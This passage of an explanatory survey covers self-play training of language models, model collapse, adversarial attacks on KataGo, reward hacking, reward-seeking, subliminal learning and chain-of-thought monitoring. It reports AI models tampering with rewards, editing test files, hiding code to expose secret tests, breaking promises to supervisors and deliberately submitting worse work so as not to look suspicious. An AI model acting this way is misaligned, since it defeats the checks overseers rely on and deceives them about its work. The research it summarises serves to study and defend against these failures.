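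The proposer's reward makes some decline likely because it encourages questions that split the solver's answers, and a vote is least reliable on those questions. AlphaGo Zero also learned from evenly matched games, but the rules of Go still determined the winner correctly.

Poor labels may not be the only reason training eventually failed. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to get worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, but the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. The researchers suspect that the models were also losing variety by training only on their own output.

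Using one network for both roles made the results worse. Only 63% of the labels were correct in the first round and 33% in the third, and the score fell in every round after the first. The researchers suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Other methods in which a model judges its own work may have the same problem.

### Open-ended tasks

Voting works only when two answers can be recognised as the same. No two essays are the same, so open-ended tasks need something that scores each answer.

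In Kuba, Gu and colleagues' *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), one model both writes instructions, as the proposer, and follows them, as the solver. A reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people would prefer, scores the answers. The solver is trained to raise this score, and the proposer is trained to lower it by setting harder tasks. After 500 updates, one of the proposer's tasks was to compare Montessori and traditional classrooms. After 1,500, another was to invent a programming language that combined Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters.

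After this training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct won 40.6% of the time when GPT-4o compared its answers with the original model's. A copy trained on instructions from an existing dataset won 40.9%. Compared with itself, the original model would win a third of the time and tie a third. The model could therefore do without outside instructions, though it still relied on an outside judge.

Even with that judge, some runs degenerated. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even those unrelated to programming. Kuba and colleagues added a second score, for which a fixed copy of the original model checked each exchange against seven criteria, such as whether the instruction was clear and the answer useful. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely, though this doesn't mean the model kept improving.

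A fixed judge also limits how far a model can go, because it can't reward improvements that it doesn't recognise. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, tried to avoid this by training the judge too. They didn't use the judge's own scores for this. They used pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's, because only the solver trains to answer questions.
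- An answer that the models build by splitting a task into parts should beat the solver's direct answer. This is the idea behind Christiano's amplification.

Claude Opus 4.8 compared the answers as a check on these assumptions. The solver's answer beat the proposer's in 88% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. The divided answer won only 21% at first, so those pairs initially trained the judge to prefer what was usually the worse answer. From the fourth round on, the divided answer won more than half, eventually reaching 70 to 80%.

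Qwen3-4B-Base improved in all ten rounds that Chu and colleagues ran, gaining a total of 9.5 points on tests with definite answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. When they kept the judge fixed instead of updating it, the model improved at a similar rate for three rounds and then levelled off. When they ran *R-Zero* on the same model, its performance peaked in round two. The ten-round improvement is the longest among these experiments, but the judge began as an existing reward model, so the system did not rely only on its own judgments at the start.

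*Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* depends less on an outside judge. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, used one model, Qwen3.6-27B, to do research tasks, judge the results and improve the way it worked. One task was to test a share-trading strategy on past prices and write a report. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a plan that divides a task among several copies of itself, specifying what each should do and report back.
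2. The copies carry out the plan. The model compares the result with the best so far, then revises the plan. This repeats several times.
3. The copies carry out the best plan 18 times, and the model ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
4. The model trains on the records of the highest-ranked attempts, with the plan removed from the instructions, so that it learns to work that way unprompted.

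The generation–verification gap here comes partly from having several copies of the model work together. Outside judges preferred their results to those of a single copy in 85% of comparisons, so the model could learn from better work than it usually produces. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly gave its network better moves to learn from than the network chose on its own.

Lee and colleagues used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the final results. On three tasks not used in training, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with the original model after one round and 69.9% after two. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, although it never trained on judging. It also improved on public research tests, including one where its score rose from 28.7% to 31.8%. On a test of command-line work, its score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

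Much of what the model learned may have been a habit of delegating work. Without instructions to do so, the original model delegated to another copy in 1 of 110 attempts, and the final model did in 87. Two rounds and three test tasks are also too few to show how far the process can go. The process had outside help too, since GPT-5.5 wrote the training tasks.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

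These results may seem to conflict with the well-known finding in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

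The main cause is that a method can drop out of the training data by chance. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use an unusual method, and the next model trains on 100 of them. The chance that none of the 100 uses the method is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens, a model that imitates its training data perfectly will never use the method again. Rare methods are more likely to be lost this way than common ones, so variety shrinks. Real models also imitate imperfectly, and each generation inherits the errors of the last.

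One way to limit the damage is to keep the original data. Shumailov and colleagues saw much less damage when they kept 10% of it in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares training on only the newest data with training on all the data accumulated so far. In a simple linear model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces the old. If the data accumulates, the nth dataset is 1/n of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/n² as large as the first one's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value.

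Another option is to filter the generated data. Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Model Collapse* that filtering could prevent collapse even when the verifier made mistakes.

The original result describes a model that imitates everything its predecessor wrote, so it does not apply directly to selected data. Selection by a verifier moves the model toward answers the verifier accepts, as the calculation in the first section showed. Reinforcement learning differs even more from plain imitation because it also makes rejected attempts less likely. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the earlier findings apply.

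Selection doesn't remove every risk, however. A perfect verifier keeps out wrong answers, but the model can still lose rare correct ones, as it did in many of the experiments that compared models over hundreds of attempts. If the model selects answers by its own votes, it can also reinforce its own mistakes. In the breakdown that Shafayat and colleagues saw, the model quickly shifted to an easy way of earning a perfect score, whereas model collapse is a gradual loss of variety.

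### How long the gains have lasted

| Experiment | Who or what judged the answers | How long gains lasted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, harder problems | The model's own votes | 400 to 600 updates | Accuracy collapsed |
| *R-Zero*, 4 billion parameters | The model's own votes | 3 rounds of 15 solver updates | Scores fell |
| *Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* | The model itself | 2 rounds | The experiment ended |
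| *J-Zero* with a fixed judge | An existing reward model | About 3 rounds | Scores levelled off |
| *J-Zero* | The same reward model, trained further in each round | 10 rounds | The experiment ended |

A round is not a standard unit, so round counts from different experiments are not directly comparable. The models tested had at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones may go more rounds before they decline. In *R-Zero*, larger models did decline later, but all of them eventually declined.

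How long the gains last seems to depend on the kind of outside check. A few hundred human answers can show when to stop training, which preserves the gains but doesn't extend them. A reward model gives the system a standard from outside itself, and in *J-Zero* the gains lasted much longer when that standard kept improving. Checks by code, documents or the rules of a game are better still, because they stay reliable as the questions get harder for the model. Absolute Zero's larger models, whose answers Python checked, were still improving on its own tasks after 200 updates, whereas *R-Zero*'s 4-billion-parameter solver got worse after 45. Even a reliable check can be open to cheating, and the two methods differ in other ways too. But when Chu and colleagues varied only whether the judge kept learning, the gains lasted at least three times as long with the judge that did.

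## What models pick up besides skill

A verifier can work as designed and still reward behavior people didn't want. This could hardly happen in Go, because winning was the whole aim and the rules determined who won. In programming, the verifier checks only whether software passes certain tests, so training can reinforce cheating, as in the earlier example of flawed tests.

Unintended traits have two possible causes that are easy to confuse. One is a flawed reward, which can do harm whether people or models wrote the problems. The other is training on model-written text, which might pass on traits that nobody selected. Most of the studies below test only one of these causes.

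### Blind spots in a superhuman Go program

Self-play left serious weaknesses even where the verifier was perfect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, which learns from self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it:

1. The adversary starts from random parameters and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
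2. It chooses its moves by tree search, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It trains only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo or one that searches more.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory. Human players would have agreed to remove them, but under the Tromp-Taylor rules, territory that still contains enemy stones doesn't count. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with KataGo losing. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while its moves could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

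The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a deeper weakness. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well beyond human strength. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour for each move.

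The adversary loses to amateur Go players. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Others have since used the trick against several other strong programs.

Self-play's theoretical guarantee against being exploited didn't protect KataGo, because game results can correct a program's mistakes only in positions that come up in its games. If KataGo evaluates a ring of stones as safe, so does the copy it plays against, and neither is likely to attack one. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

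### Attempts to repair KataGo

Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost almost every game, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the attack.

Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games, and then they trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary, but new ones could still defeat it.

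| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Attack | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | Ring | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | Ring, adapted | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | Ring, adapted | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring, adapted | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | Ring, from the final round | 42% |
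| After nine rounds | 512 | Ring, from a new adversary | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. Training the new adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searched a lot. But KataGo apparently had to learn to stop each version of the ring attack separately, while a person who has learned to stop one version can stop them all. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a very different design, and the ring attack still worked. They consider self-play a likely cause because this result ruled out the network design.

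These studies show that a program can train on millions of correctly scored games and still fail in situations it rarely created for itself. A model that writes its own problems could have similar gaps. Because KataGo learned from its own games, the studies test reinforcement learning and self-generated data together. They don't show that self-play strengthened an unwanted trait or that games by human players would have prevented the problem.

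### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking means getting a high score from the verifier without doing the task as intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested for this using four kinds of task with hidden loopholes, such as a chance for the model to tamper with its reward or grade its own work. The models often learned to use the loopholes during reinforcement learning, though nobody told them to.

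In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how such cheating can spread to other behaviour, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises along with related work. Training that rewards open cheating also makes models misbehave on prompts unlike those they trained on. One explanation is that the model learns to seek the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task properly. A model that has learned this from flawed programming tests may seek approval wherever something seems to be grading its work.

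The Anthropic study is evidence about reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. The model learned from its own attempts, as models always do in reinforcement learning, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of self-generated data.

Højmark and colleagues also collect examples from recent models. A preview version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

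*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)*, a survey, describes how a shortcut that works on one task can become a general strategy for pursuing rewards. It adds that the model and its evaluator can adapt to each other, which may strengthen this strategy or just hide it.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model can cheat without knowing what a reward is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin in circles in a boat-racing game because this earned points. Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking if it reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on that. Such a model may behave well, but it might, for example, decide against faking a program's test results only because it thinks a grader would notice.

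Reward-seeking is therefore hard to detect. As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that tries to please the grader does the same things as one that tries to help. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of documents about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
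2. They train one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same task and compare their behaviour.

If the model ignores the grader, swapping the grader's supposed preferences should not shift the model's behaviour towards the new ones. The researchers tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the work.

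| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to that 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. It would mostly keep its promise if it thought the grader wanted it to, even though, according to the same documents, OpenAI's leadership didn't. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

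They also tested harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. To compare choices that start from very different rates, they measured changes in log-odds, where the odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate. A rise from 50% to about 92% multiplies the odds by 11, as does a rise from 90% to 99%. On average across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the results changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at learning from the documents.

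The result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main programming tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. RLVR may not have made Olmo more reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

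They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat by rewarding any program that passed its tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The average shift towards the grader's preference on a simple choice of programming style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. Like the o3 experiment, this is evidence about the reward, not about who wrote the training data.

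### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls this account Trait Selection Decomposition. The account predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

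The calculation that showed why rewarding correct answers favours sound reasoning applies to any trait. If a share s of the model's attempts show the trait, and they earn an average reward of r₁ while the others earn r₀, training pushes up the log-odds of the trait in proportion to

s(1 − s)(r₁ − r₀).

Training therefore makes the trait more common only if attempts that show it receive higher rewards than attempts that don't. The effect is weak while the trait is rare, because training has few such attempts to reinforce.

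Suppose a training run has 12,000 updates, divided equally among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has 1,200 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 kinds, and 120 if there are 100. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, so it has 12,000 chances in both cases.

The same reasoning applies to good habits that help everywhere, such as checking arithmetic, so variety alone doesn't favour bad traits over good ones. The calculation is also the same whether people or models write the tasks. But self-play can easily produce new kinds of task, so it may increase the pressure towards reward-seeking if the grader has flaws that a model can learn to predict. None of the self-play experiments tested this.

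### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact (2026)* describes the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", without mentioning cats.
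3. A second model, the student, trains only on these numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers with enthusiasm that it loves cats.

This directly tests training on model-written data, without reinforcement learning. As with a hidden goal, a filter would find nothing in the text to remove. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities (2026)* reports that other researchers have passed on abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger) in this way.

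A short calculation shows why the effect is strongest between closely related models. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the trait changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to each parameter. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The agreement between that direction and Δ is

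Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which can't be negative. So learning to match the teacher on any subject, even lists of numbers, tends to move the student towards the teacher's parameters, including those that produce the trait. If the two networks start out different, the calculation gives no such guarantee.

Experiments only partly support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation (2026)* tested three animal preferences and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen, two unrelated families of models. A Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats, and 1.2% afterward. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining (2026)* found that preferences can pass between models that began with different random parameters, and even between models trained on different text, so a shared base is not always necessary.

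Researchers also disagree about how the teacher passes on the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to a model's internal activity. An instruction such as "you love cats" works much like adding this pattern, and the student learns to produce a similar one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead links the effect in open models to LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

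The student may also learn a trait that differs from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning (2026)* gave teachers one of 30 favourite colours and found that students often came to prefer a related colour. Sometimes the preference for the related colour grew more than the preference for the teacher's colour. A test for only the teacher's trait would miss these changes.

DeepSeek's training of R1 meets the usual conditions for subliminal learning, because the models that wrote the solutions and the models trained on them shared a base. Restarting from that base discards any unwanted changes in the old network, but training on the old network's solutions could bring some of them back. It is not known whether this happened. In most experiments on subliminal learning, researchers deliberately gave the teacher model a harmless preference and studied one round of training. These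 experiments show that a model can inherit a trait, but not that the trait grows from one model to the next.

### Self-evolving agents and self-set rewards

The best-known warning sign from self-play is a single example that Zhao and colleagues, who developed Absolute Zero, called an "uh-oh moment". While training on its own problems, a Llama 3.1-8B model planned a very convoluted program and wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The model was acting as the proposer, and its instructions asked for challenging problems, so it was partly doing what it had been told. Zhao and colleagues didn't report how often such passages appeared, or whether the model wrote them before training, so the example isn't evidence that self-play made such behaviour more common, though it is a reason to measure it.

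*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of agents that improve themselves as they work. It calls harmful changes in these agents "misevolution" and reports them even in agents built on strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks. Others wrote tools with security flaws and then reused them.

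These risks come from material the agent produced itself, but they don't all depend on training. An agent that stores memories or writes tools can change its behaviour while its parameters stay the same. For example, if it remembers that refunds pleased past customers, it might start giving refunds to everyone. The study is good evidence that self-improvement can weaken safety, but much of it concerns a different process from the one that produced R1-Zero.

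In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own rewards. After each answer, the program asked the model to score itself from 0 to 9, without giving any criteria, and used the score as the reward. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order.

Each of the 60 runs produced a somewhat different personality. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but some trained versions identified themselves as Llama-3, and one called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Many trained versions claimed to have feelings, which the original always denied, but many of these versions also answered "yes" to almost anything. One version learned to praise its own answers and announce that they deserved full marks.

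Zhong describes this as a toy project, and the model has only 2 billion parameters. It tests self-generated data and reinforcement learning together, with no outside standard. The traits began as small random differences that the model then rewarded, so they grew in an unpredictable direction. An outside verifier would have limited this drift only where it affected correctness, because a correct answer to an equation earns the same reward whatever the model's personality.

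### Whether the reasoning stays readable

A chain of thought can help people notice these problems, since reward-seeking models often write out guesses about what the grader will reward. But the reasoning can become hard to read when training rewards only the final answer. For instance, R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, and the reward that DeepSeek later added to prevent this slightly lowered performance.

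Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of attempts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of attempts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

Monitors that look inside the network can catch some of these cases. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which describes using such a monitor on a sample of training attempts. In about 5% of them, the monitor found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, this kind of unwritten reasoning became more common during training.

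Penalising a model for writing that it plans to cheat could make matters worse, by the calculation for traits above. If cheating still earns a reward and admitting it brings a penalty, attempts that cheat without admitting it earn the most. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it would not train the chain of thought to follow the company's policies, because it wanted to be able to monitor the model's actual reasoning.

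Models can also work out that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users over the grader, but its stated reason was that graders would reward that choice.

### What has worked against these problems

The simplest remedy is to prevent cheating from earning a reward. Wei and colleagues did this by restoring the original test files before checking a repair. Developers can close a loophole this way only after they have found it.

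Another method, inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from cheating. During training, the instructions openly allow the shortcut, so a model that takes it isn't disobeying. This is meant to keep the model from also learning to defy people's wishes. Højmark and colleagues describe the benefit as partial. *Conditional misalignment (2026)* found that this and other common fixes can hide bad behaviour instead of removing it, so that the model behaves well in ordinary tests but misbehaves when something in the prompt triggers it.

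To find the parts of the data that carry a trait in subliminal learning, Schrodi and colleagues looked for the few places where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. Leaving these places out of the student's training removed most of the effect, but this method requires knowing which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* itself identifies acquired traits from the changes in the student's parameters, without access to the training data.

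Extra safety training helps less if the model is already trying to please graders. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that trained models not to scheme. The good behaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The model may have learned when honesty is rewarded rather than to be honest.

Still, reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts can make it safer if it rewards the right behavior. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. It reported that the models hacked rewards and deceived less in other areas, and better resisted later attempts to make them misbehave. OpenAI didn't release the details of its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. They trained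 on 51,200 attempts, using 100 rounds of GRPO with 32 prompts per round and 16 attempts at each.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved on subjects outside its training and on general alignment tests. It also became better at resisting prompts that told it to take on a harmful personality. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

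These results suggest that a model can learn from its own output without becoming less safe. The process that reinforces cheating can also reinforce honesty if honest attempts earn more reward. But a reward-seeking model would also learn to behave well in such training, so better test scores alone can't rule out that the model is seeking reward. Researchers could check by changing the trained model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and seeing whether it stays honest when it thinks dishonesty would be rewarded.
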